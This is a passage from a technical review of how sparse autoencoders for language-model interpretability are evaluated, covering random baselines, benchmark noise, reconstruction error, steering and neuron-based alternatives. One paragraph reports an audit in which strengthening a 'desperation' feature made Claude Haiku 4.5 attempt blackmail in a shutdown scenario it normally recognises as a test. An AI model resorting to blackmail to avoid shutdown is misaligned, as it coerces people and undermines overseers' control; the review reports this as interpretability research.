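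On Gemma, the average automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the best-scoring latents in the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs had abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs. The criticism seems right, but their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The headline figures use whichever baseline did best on each score, and on Gemma no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. Trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 of their comparisons, higher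 probing accuracy in 21 and higher RAVEL scores in 20. Each comparison had only three seeds per SAE, too few to detect small differences reliably.

The baselines' RAVEL scores on Llama were similar to the trained SAE's, but this also provides little evidence about whether RAVEL can detect a bad dictionary. The trained SAE scored only 0.53, and an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, so the baselines could hardly have scored much lower. The same was true at layer 19 of Gemma, where every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

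### How random the baselines are

Of the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE, but it also has the most freedom to learn. A unit vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and training can turn this component in any direction perpendicular to the starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature being close enough for a latent to reach from any of the 73,728 random directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a soft-frozen latent that points almost exactly along the feature, but a latent could still learn part of the feature and reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. That would be a substantial match, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02.

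They also tried stricter limits on Gemma. The table compares these results with those for a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random starting directions.

| Lowest similarity allowed | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
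| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and RAVEL scores hardly change between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, and infer that these scores do not depend on whether the directions are meaningful. The first row suggests another explanation for RAVEL. Allowing a learned component of just 0.31 closes about three quarters of the gap in RAVEL score between the fully frozen decoder and the trained SAE, and recovers more than half of the lost explained variance. A soft-frozen SAE's good RAVEL score may therefore come from what it has learned rather than from its random part.

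The same point applies to their suggestion that ordinary SAEs may learn "lazily", by slightly adjusting random directions, because slight adjustments can account for much of what an SAE has learned. After 5% of training, most decoder directions in one JumpReLU SAE were still close to where they began, but explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end.

With a fully frozen decoder, whose directions really are random, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues drew those directions to match the way real activations vary, which raised the score somewhat. With directions drawn uniformly, it was 0.46.

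A frozen random decoder is a poor test of probing and interpretability scores. Both scores depend only on when a latent is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder was fully trained. A latent can be active on exactly the right texts and still add a random direction to the reconstruction. Good scores for this baseline show that the two measures don't depend on the decoder, which already follows from their definitions.

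The frozen encoder is the only baseline in which the patterns of activity are random, and it matters most for these two scores. On Gemma, it did clearly worse than the trained SAE but better than chance. It beat chance partly because probing picks the best latent out of 73,728, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some latents in such a large dictionary will match a concept by accident.

The network's own training probably also helps frozen encoders produce interpretable latents. If the network places texts about similar things close together, a random direction with a high enough threshold will sometimes pick out one such group. An interpretable latent from a frozen encoder may therefore reflect something the network has learned, even though the SAE did little to find it. The random transformers are a different control from the frozen baselines because they remove what the network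 learns rather than what the SAE learns.

### Shuffled decoders and noisy scores

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin tested the scores in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests. In one check, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, so that each latent contributed another latent's direction. In a second check, Chanin replaced all the weights with random ones and set the threshold to keep L0 the same.

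| SAE | Probing with five latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Random weights | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Shuffling the decoder left the first two scores unchanged, so neither is evidence that a latent's direction matches its label. RAVEL did detect the shuffling. The random SAE scored lower than the original on every measure, though Chanin warns that a casual reader might mistake its probing score for that of a weak but meaningful SAE.

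A score that fails on a damaged SAE can still be useful for comparing ordinary ones. On the SynthSAEBench data, Chanin compared 35 normally trained SAEs and a few controls. SAEs whose decoder directions matched the true ones more closely tended to have higher probing accuracy for the features they had room to learn (rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87). Probing doesn't use the decoder, but normal training improves the encoder and decoder together. Probing accuracy also reached its ceiling early. With 16 latents per concept, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between matched directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

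Two other SAEBench scores did much worse. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting latents can remove a classifier's bias, such as using gender to predict profession. In the artificial data, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored a perfect one built from the true features. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting latents for one category harms that category's classifier more than it harms classifiers for related categories. At the usual setting, this score had essentially no correlation with how well the directions matched. On Gemma, with 500 latents deleted, both scores fell during training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

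Noise makes small differences hard to interpret even for the better scores. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with different seeds and calculated how large a difference between two single-run scores must be to be unlikely to arise by chance. The threshold was 0.035 for SAEBench's probing test with one latent, and 0.004 for a newer version with 113 classification tasks instead of 5 datasets. For automated interpretability it was 0.016 with 1,000 latents, and it would be larger with the 200 that Korznikov and colleagues used. The difference between their scores of 0.90 and 0.88 is therefore too small to show whether the trained SAE's latents were more interpretable than the soft-frozen ones.

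The scores also vary between training runs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those were reconstruction measures. On several others, including one-latent probing, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each design once could easily pick a variant that scored best only by chance.

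### What a score has to show

A score supports a claim only when it would probably be lower if the claim were false, so the right comparison depends on the claim.

The average interpretability score usually doesn't distinguish a trained network from a random one, so it can't show that latents reflect what the network has learned. Repeatability is a better test, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights. Heap and colleagues also separated trained from random models by checking whether latents had both a good description and activity spread over many tokens, but they offer this as a proof of concept. Spread alone isn't enough, because latents from the noise control were also spread widely.

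To show that training affected when an SAE's latents are active, researchers should compare the SAE with one that has a frozen encoder of the same size, because a larger dictionary produces more accidental matches. A claim about a latent's direction needs a score that falls when the decoder is shuffled, such as RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside any new SAE design, on the same data and with several seeds where possible, and examining the gap between the design and the baselines separately for each score.

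None of this validates an individual latent. If the sampled share of 30% held across a dictionary of 73,728 latents with a frozen encoder, about 22,000 would pass a cut-off of 0.7. A researcher who finds a latent labelled "deception" with a score of 0.7 therefore has little reason yet to trust the label. A harder test would replace the random inactive texts with ones that resemble deception, such as honest mistakes, fiction and jokes, and check that the latent stays inactive on them.

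## What the reconstruction leaves out and whether the model uses the directions

Scoring latents one at a time can't show what the whole dictionary leaves out. An SAE splits each activation x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e = x − x̂. Researchers interpret the latents that produce x̂ and usually ignore e, so their account misses any information that is only in e.

### Running the model on reconstructions

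To find out how much the model depends on e, researchers process a text as usual up to the SAE's layer, replace x with x̂ at every token, which removes e, and run the later layers on the result. Then they compare the model's loss with its normal value. The loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, p is typically about 0.14, and at a loss of 3 it is about 0.05.

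Papers often report the result as the share of loss recovered:

1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. Using zeros destroys most of what the model was computing, so L₀ is very high and even a poor SAE scores well by comparison.

Some researchers therefore argue for measuring the damage as lost training compute. They estimate how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss the original model has when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, a small rise in loss can equal a large cut in compute. The table gives an invented example with L = 2 and L₀ = 13, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 10%.

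| Loss on reconstructions | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 98% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 0.8% |
| 3.0 | 91% | 0.014% |

The first row is close to a real figure for GPT-4. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4, running on a TopK SAE's reconstructions, predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. This drop in performance comes from an SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through the network requires SAEs at many layers, and the drops may add up.

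The compute figure depends on a reliable curve of loss against compute, which is hard to fit. Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. GPT-4 with an SAE inserted may have lost many rare facts but kept skills that a model trained with a tenth of the compute never learned. The figure therefore measures the damage in a meaningful unit, but not the share of features that the SAE missed. A low loss also doesn't prove that a dictionary is good, because a dictionary that copied the network's neurons would preserve the loss without explaining anything.

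### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, starting from the case where an SAE merely lacks latents for some features. If an activation x is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions and some of them have no latent, the error is the part of x along those missing directions. Multiplying x by a fixed matrix extracts that part, so an error due to missing features should be linearly predictable from x.

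Engels and colleagues fitted the matrix that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation, using 150,000 activations, and tested it on 97,000 others. They did this for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The matrix predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. They call the part of the error that the matrix predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error".

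The two parts behave differently as SAEs grow. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with the curve 0.186 + 2.708W^−0.317, where W is the number of latents. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 throughout. Those fits give the following breakdown:

| Latents | Unexplained variance | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
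|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| No limit | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

If the trend continued, no dictionary at this sparsity would explain more than about 81% of the variance. The last row is an extrapolation from a single layer, and in some other layers the nonlinear part shrank slightly as the dictionary grew. But OpenAI's researchers had also found that error levels off above zero as SAEs grow. They suggested that activations might include a component with denser structure than SAE features, such as random noise.

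Larger SAEs also fail in much the same places as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of a large SAE's error on each token fairly well by multiplying a small SAE's error on that token by a constant. So if an SAE reconstructs a passage badly, a larger one probably won't fix the problem.

The model uses what is in the error. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. They also describe a dispute over whether SAE errors are unusually harmful. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that these errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length. Later work found no such difference when it compared SAE errors with changes that moved one real activation toward another. SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as other changes along directions in which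 activations actually vary.

### Straight features can leave a nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer features than the rest of the error that a larger SAE would learn. They leave open what else it contains, so their result doesn't show that it consists of the network's nonlinear features, which an SAE can't represent by design.

An SAE can produce nonlinear error even when every feature is a direction, because its own encoder is nonlinear. Suppose a network has only one feature, which is a direction, and its strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The SAE's latent reconstructs the feature perfectly when its strength is above 0.5 and outputs zero when it is below. The error then equals the strength below 0.5 and is zero above it. The best linear prediction of this error from the strength captures only 20% of its variance,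 so the other 80% counts as nonlinear.

Engels and colleagues tested whether a better encoder would reduce the error. They kept the dictionary and the number of active latents the same, but found each code with gradient pursuit, which builds up a code step by step. The total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a crude encoder is unlikely to explain most of that part. The sparsity limit could still be a cause, because the search still had to leave out weak features once it had used up its latents. The nonlinear part shrank when SAEs had more active latents, as it would if the limit were partly responsible. Curved concepts could also contribute, since approximating a curve with short straight pieces leaves an error that bends with the curve.

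The strongest hint that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind comes from training a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear error left 59%. Latents from the second SAE were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are small, and the second SAE still explained 41% of the variance in an error that the researchers suspected contained few linear features.

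That looks like an SAE finding directions because it is built to find them, but the directions could also really be in the error. In the threshold example, the nonlinear error lies entirely along the feature's own direction, so a second SAE would be right to find that direction again. The experiment can't distinguish these two explanations, but it does show that interpretable latents would be poor evidence that the nonlinear error consists of linear features.

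### Steering puts the error back

Explaining an activation and controlling a model are separate tests, and an SAE can do badly at the first and well at the second. To steer with latent i, researchers usually fix its strength at a chosen value α, decode the edited code and then add the original error e back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the procedure. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited latent cancels out, and the activation that the model receives is

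x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

Steering with an SAE amounts to adding a multiple of one direction to the original activation. If the model's behaviour then changes as the latent's label predicts, that is evidence about that direction but not about whether the dictionary is complete, because the steered activation still contains everything the dictionary missed.

### One vector for four tasks

Two experiments by Hewitt call into question what even successful steering shows about a direction. In one, a single vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four lengths. In the other, the sum of two vectors steered it towards an unrelated third task. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting their entries to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much.

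The four-task result is less surprising given how much freedom the optimisation had. A steering vector for a common language model has thousands of entries, and in Hewitt's first experiment it had to meet only four requirements. Such vectors could well exist in a network that stores all its everyday concepts as straight directions. Similarly, small, optimised changes to a photograph can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. These changes reveal a weakness in the classifier but provide little evidence about how it represents either object.

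Besides asking critics to define "natural", Hewitt argues that it would be odd to dismiss vectors found by gradient descent as artificial, because they steer better than the usual alternatives and do less harm to the quality of the text. Hewitt adds that the main alternative, the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, is also strange, because in a space with thousands of dimensions an average may resemble none of the points that went into it.

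Under one testable definition, a vector is natural if activations on ordinary text vary along it by about as much as the steering adds. SAE directions would have to pass this test too, and they might fail at the strengths people use for steering, because researchers often choose α for its effect on the output rather than from the latent's usual range.

Hewitt regards the linear behaviour of some directions as an interesting approximation, not a fact to base safety work on. An SAE label tested at one steering strength may therefore not hold at another. Hewitt recommends evaluating each intervention rigorously rather than trusting the theory.

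Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether vectors that steer towards a concept contain the SAE latent for that concept. Shukla used an SAE to decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching latent was among the top 20 latents in at most 0.4% of cases, which wasn't significantly better than chance for any combination of method and layer.

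Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis, but the test also depends on the SAE. The matching latent may be mislabelled, or the SAE may have split the concept among many latents. The SAE may also decompose steering vectors badly because it was trained on activations. For instance, a steering vector can subtract something from an activation, but a latent's strength can't be negative. The result is good evidence that steering vectors and SAE latents are different descriptions of what the model does, but it doesn't show which description is closer to the one the model uses.

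### AxBench and the reply to it

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compares SAEs with other ways of steering a model. The model receives an ordinary request, such as "where should I visit today?", and the steering method has to make the response include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model then gives the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, for following the request and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0.

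According to Peng and colleagues' summary of the results, SAEs were worse at getting the model to include the concept than either fine-tuning or simply asking for it in the prompt. Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because, like steering with an SAE, it changes the model's internal computation.

Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that part of the problem was the labels. Wu and colleagues had used SAEs with existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public website. Jørgensen and Hansen built labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their own posts. They worked as follows:

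1. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share exceeded a threshold.
2. They scored each pair of latent and tag with a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common the tag is, and dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts.
3. They kept pairs whose latent appeared to influence the model's output, and took the best 50.

They tested the method on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 11 forums and SAEs with about 131,000 latents. For several forums, the average steering score reached the level Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better overall, but its lead nearly disappeared on the score for including the concept.

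That is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs, because the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' original concepts and the SAE score from the new tags. Prompting also improved with the new tags, which Jørgensen and Hansen think may be because simpler labels are easier for the model to understand. LoRA might have improved too if they had rerun it on the new tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, from 20 candidates, while Wu and colleagues used one strength for all of them.

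The selection method also limits what the result shows about a typical latent. Fifty pairs from each of 11 forums give at most 550 latents per layer, about 0.4% of the dictionary. The result establishes that some latents do what their labels suggest when researchers turn them up. Selecting latents without checking their influence on the output made only a modest difference, so a close match between a latent's activity and a human tag already predicted its effect fairly well. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising, because a latent can be active when a concept is present without causing the model to talk about it.

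The benchmark adds some uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the judge gave no points for the concept even though the response plainly contained it or something close to it. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give some higher ratings than a language model did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

The evidence is mixed on whether sparsity predicts which latents steer well. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models to test whether more interpretable latents are more useful for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen report that this study found some correlation, most clearly in JumpReLU SAEs with few active latents. In their own test, however, SAEs with many active latents steered about as well as those with few.

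### Two features for green

Steering can also fail because a label correctly describes when a latent is active but is too vague about what the latent does. Anthropic gave an example in May 2026 using features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents read from one layer and help reconstruct the outputs of later ones. Two of these features were active on the word "green" in similar texts, and both directly raised the probability of words for green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

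The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The one that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into features for hex codes, which specify colours as numbers in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed this second feature, the model's answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue. The model therefore used both features, but for different purposes, even though they had the same label.

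Anthropic then tested how well the usual information predicts which feature will matter. It assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to rank the candidates. In the scores below, 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
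|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The score in the first row is barely better than guessing, yet most researchers label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. Anthropic chose hard groups whose candidates look alike, and ten groups is a small sample, so the score doesn't mean that such labels are useless in general. But similar-looking latents are common in large dictionaries, and someone auditing a model often has to tell them apart.

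Anthropic describes one such case, in which researchers tested several features that seemed to concern desperation. In the test scenario, an AI system about to be shut down has material it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made it attempt blackmail when strengthened. That feature was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. An auditor who had picked one of the others by its label might have wrongly concluded that desperation had no effect on the model's behaviour.

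### Detecting concepts with and without an SAE

Detecting a concept is easier than steering, because the latent only has to be active at the right times. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. As Peng and colleagues describe the design, one classifier used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of a text, and another used an SAE's latents for the same token. The SAE classifier didn't outperform the one using activations in any setting Kantamneni's team tried, including those with few examples, wrong labels or a concept that was absent from most examples. On AxBench's detection task, four other methods beat SAEs, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model.

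Peng and colleagues attribute the result to the SAE discarding information, so that its latents give a classifier less information than the activations do. That explanation is true but incomplete. With many examples, a classifier on the activations should do at least as well as one on the latents, since the latents are computed from the activations. With few examples, a good SAE should have an advantage. If one latent matched the concept, a classifier would only need to find that latent, whereas a classifier on the activations has to learn thousands of weights. The lack of an advantage with few examples suggests that the latents often didn't match the concepts people wanted to detect.

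Logistic regression on activations also fits a single direction, and it did well. A suitable direction therefore existed for these concepts, and the SAE didn't provide anything better. This failure comes from which directions the SAE learned, because of its sparsity penalty, its encoder or its training data, rather than from the assumption that concepts are directions.

Such results led Google DeepMind to give SAEs a lower priority in 2025. But Peng and colleagues note that the evidence on known concepts has since become more mixed, and that some newer methods do well, especially when resources are limited.

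### Looking for concepts that nobody specified

*Position*, by Peng and colleagues, argues that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. Detection and steering start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, while in discovery the researcher is still looking for the concept. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on a headline, or what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A prompt or a classifier can't answer such questions directly, because someone has to tell it which concept to look for. An SAE supplies a list of candidates. Peng and colleagues call the concepts found this way "unknown", meaning only that the researcher couldn't have named the right one in advance, so even a familiar concept such as surprise may qualify.

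Whether a discovery is free of the SAE's bias depends on what the discovery is about. In studies of headlines or speeches, researchers use the SAE to generate hypotheses about texts. If a latent for protests predicts clicks, for example, a researcher can put the hypothesis into words, have people mark which new headlines mention protests, and check whether those headlines get more clicks. This test doesn't use the SAE, so a badly formed latent can waste the researcher's time but can't make a false hypothesis pass. It also doesn't matter whether the language model uses the latent's direction.

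The check on new data is essential because a long list of latents produces many accidental matches. If none of 10,000 latents were related to clicks, about 500 would still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate. Even with this check, the SAE's bias affects which hypotheses researchers consider. They won't test a cause of clicks that has no latent, or whose latents are too fragmented to label.

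Discoveries about a network are harder to check because they are claims about the model's internal computation, which people can't confirm by reading texts. Intervention is the natural test. The example of the two green features shows that it can work, but also that a test on the wrong prompt can easily miss a real effect. Even when an intervention confirms that a direction affects the model's output, it can't confirm that the latent is the unit the model uses, since a direction that mixes two concepts may also change the output.

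Peng and colleagues are right that an SAE can be useful for discovery even if it loses to a classifier. A latent that is active on most instances of a concept may be enough to draw a researcher's attention to it. The researcher can then collect examples, train a better classifier and stop using the SAE. But their argument separates known and unknown concepts too sharply. An SAE is trained without information about which concepts people can already name. If it lacks a good latent for some share of those concepts, it probably lacks one for at least as large a share of the concepts people can't name. Tests on known concepts are therefore among the few ways to estimate how much a search for unknown ones would miss.

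The estimate matters most in safety work, where a researcher may want to conclude that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive. Failing to find a latent for deception would be much weaker evidence than finding one and confirming its effect, because the tendency could lie in the error, be spread over many latents or be too rare in the training text. Researchers can compute the size of the error for every token, and passages where it is unusually large are worth reading directly. A small error doesn't show that nothing important is missing, since a concept can strongly affect the model's behaviour while accounting for very little of the variance.

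## What methods with other assumptions find in the same networks

Scores computed from an SAE's own output can't show what the method misses by design. Researchers can learn more by studying the same networks with methods that make different assumptions. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose half of all candidate concepts are real, and a method reports 80% of the real ones and 20% of the rest. A concept it reports then has an 80% chance of being real. If a second method with the same error rates also reports the concept, that chance rises to 94% if the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, but stays at 80% if they always make the same mistakes.

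SAEs and linear probes share the assumption that concepts are directions. Probes are still useful for checking an SAE's penalty and encoder. In the spelling tests, they found words that the letter latents had missed. But they can't test whether a concept is a direction, because a linear probe can only find directions. A linear probe predicted character counts in Claude almost perfectly, even though Claude represents them along a curve. SpaDE's encoder and the Ising grouping of latents have the same limit, since both keep the linear decoder.

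### The network's own neurons

The most direct alternative is to study neurons, the units that SAEs were meant to replace. Each transformer layer has a block of neurons called an MLP. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer. Studying neurons requires no dictionary, sparsity penalty or random seed. But it assumes that single neurons are meaningful units, which many researchers stopped believing because so many neurons looked polysemantic.

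*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay from Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata helped produce. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the vision model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

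Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed unrelated concepts because there were too few neurons, the retrained ones should have mixed them too. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated ones.

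The claim about language models rests on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can be active in a positive or negative direction, and Cammarata calls each direction a pole. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% weren't yet understood. In 2023, OpenAI's automated interpretability project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

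Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which what a neuron detects broadens in steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in networks where superposition was impossible, which independently supports half of this argument. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point in general terms, and one example it gives is a network whose features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. However, the neurons in Bricken and colleagues' networks mixed unrelated inputs, which counts against the idea that the inputs a neuron mixes are nearly always related.

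### What counts as one job

Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before a rater ignores it, and on what the rater counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Raters who include weak activations will find that a neuron responds to more things, though usually related ones. Cammarata also warns against treating the figure as precise, and says it stayed in the essay partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

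Recursive generalization makes the count harder to test, because raters who may connect two uses of a neuron through several intermediate steps can connect almost any two. A fair control would be to show raters artificial neurons, each made by combining the activating texts of two randomly chosen real neurons, and count how many they judge to have a single function.

Whether a neuron appears to have one job or several also depends on whether raters look at its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention John.

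Few neurons look mixed when judged by their output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They read the outputs with the J-lens, which has its own assumptions. Anthropic describes it as a single linear map at each layer, fitted by averaging over many token positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the result. A linear map to words favours contributions that are directions words can name. The 1% figure is therefore evidence about the neurons that doesn't depend on an SAE's dictionary, but it still relies on part of the linear assumption that SAEs make.

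In Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined what a neuron does instead of how many concepts it has. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its activations into modes with similar connections. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. However, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

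They also tested written descriptions of neurons in three ways. A language model that saw only the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but overly broad descriptions of SAE latents also scored well on this easy comparison. The other two tests are harder. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The researchers could also use descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

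### How many neurons a token needs

Even if individual neurons are interpretable, a network could still be hard to understand if every token used too many of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. At each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

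inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models and found a less encouraging trend. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, though by as little as 1.4-fold in one.

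Many public SAEs use fewer than 100 latents to describe a token at a layer, which is a much shorter description. But this comparison is too favorable to SAEs, because researchers don't usually require them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9% when every layer is replaced at once.

The Goodfire figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left a shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. According to inneratom-ai, counting its neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%, and ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from sorting tokens into groups before measuring it. It is not yet known whether this also happens in Goodfire's model. These results concern sparsity, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have a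 single function.

The choice of texts may matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations should be tested on inputs where a model might behave unexpectedly, including jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that it has to learn from the prompt. This is a reasonable requirement for any method that researchers want to use for safety. It applies to SAEs too, because the concepts they find depend on their training text.

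### What legible neurons leave for SAEs to do

If most neurons are interpretable, the problem that SAEs were built to solve is smaller than it seemed. Someone studying an MLP could interpret its neurons directly and avoid feature absorption, feature hedging and dependence on the random seed. They would also have no reconstruction error, because the network itself computes with those neurons.

Even if every MLP neuron had exactly one function, superposition could remain in the residual stream, where many SAEs are trained. An MLP usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors its neurons add to the stream can't all be at right angles, and their contributions would still need to be separated. An SAE is one way to separate them. Another is to record what each neuron added, although attention layers also add to the stream.

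Facts are a further difficulty. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so people can still interpret them, but no single neuron holds the fact.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

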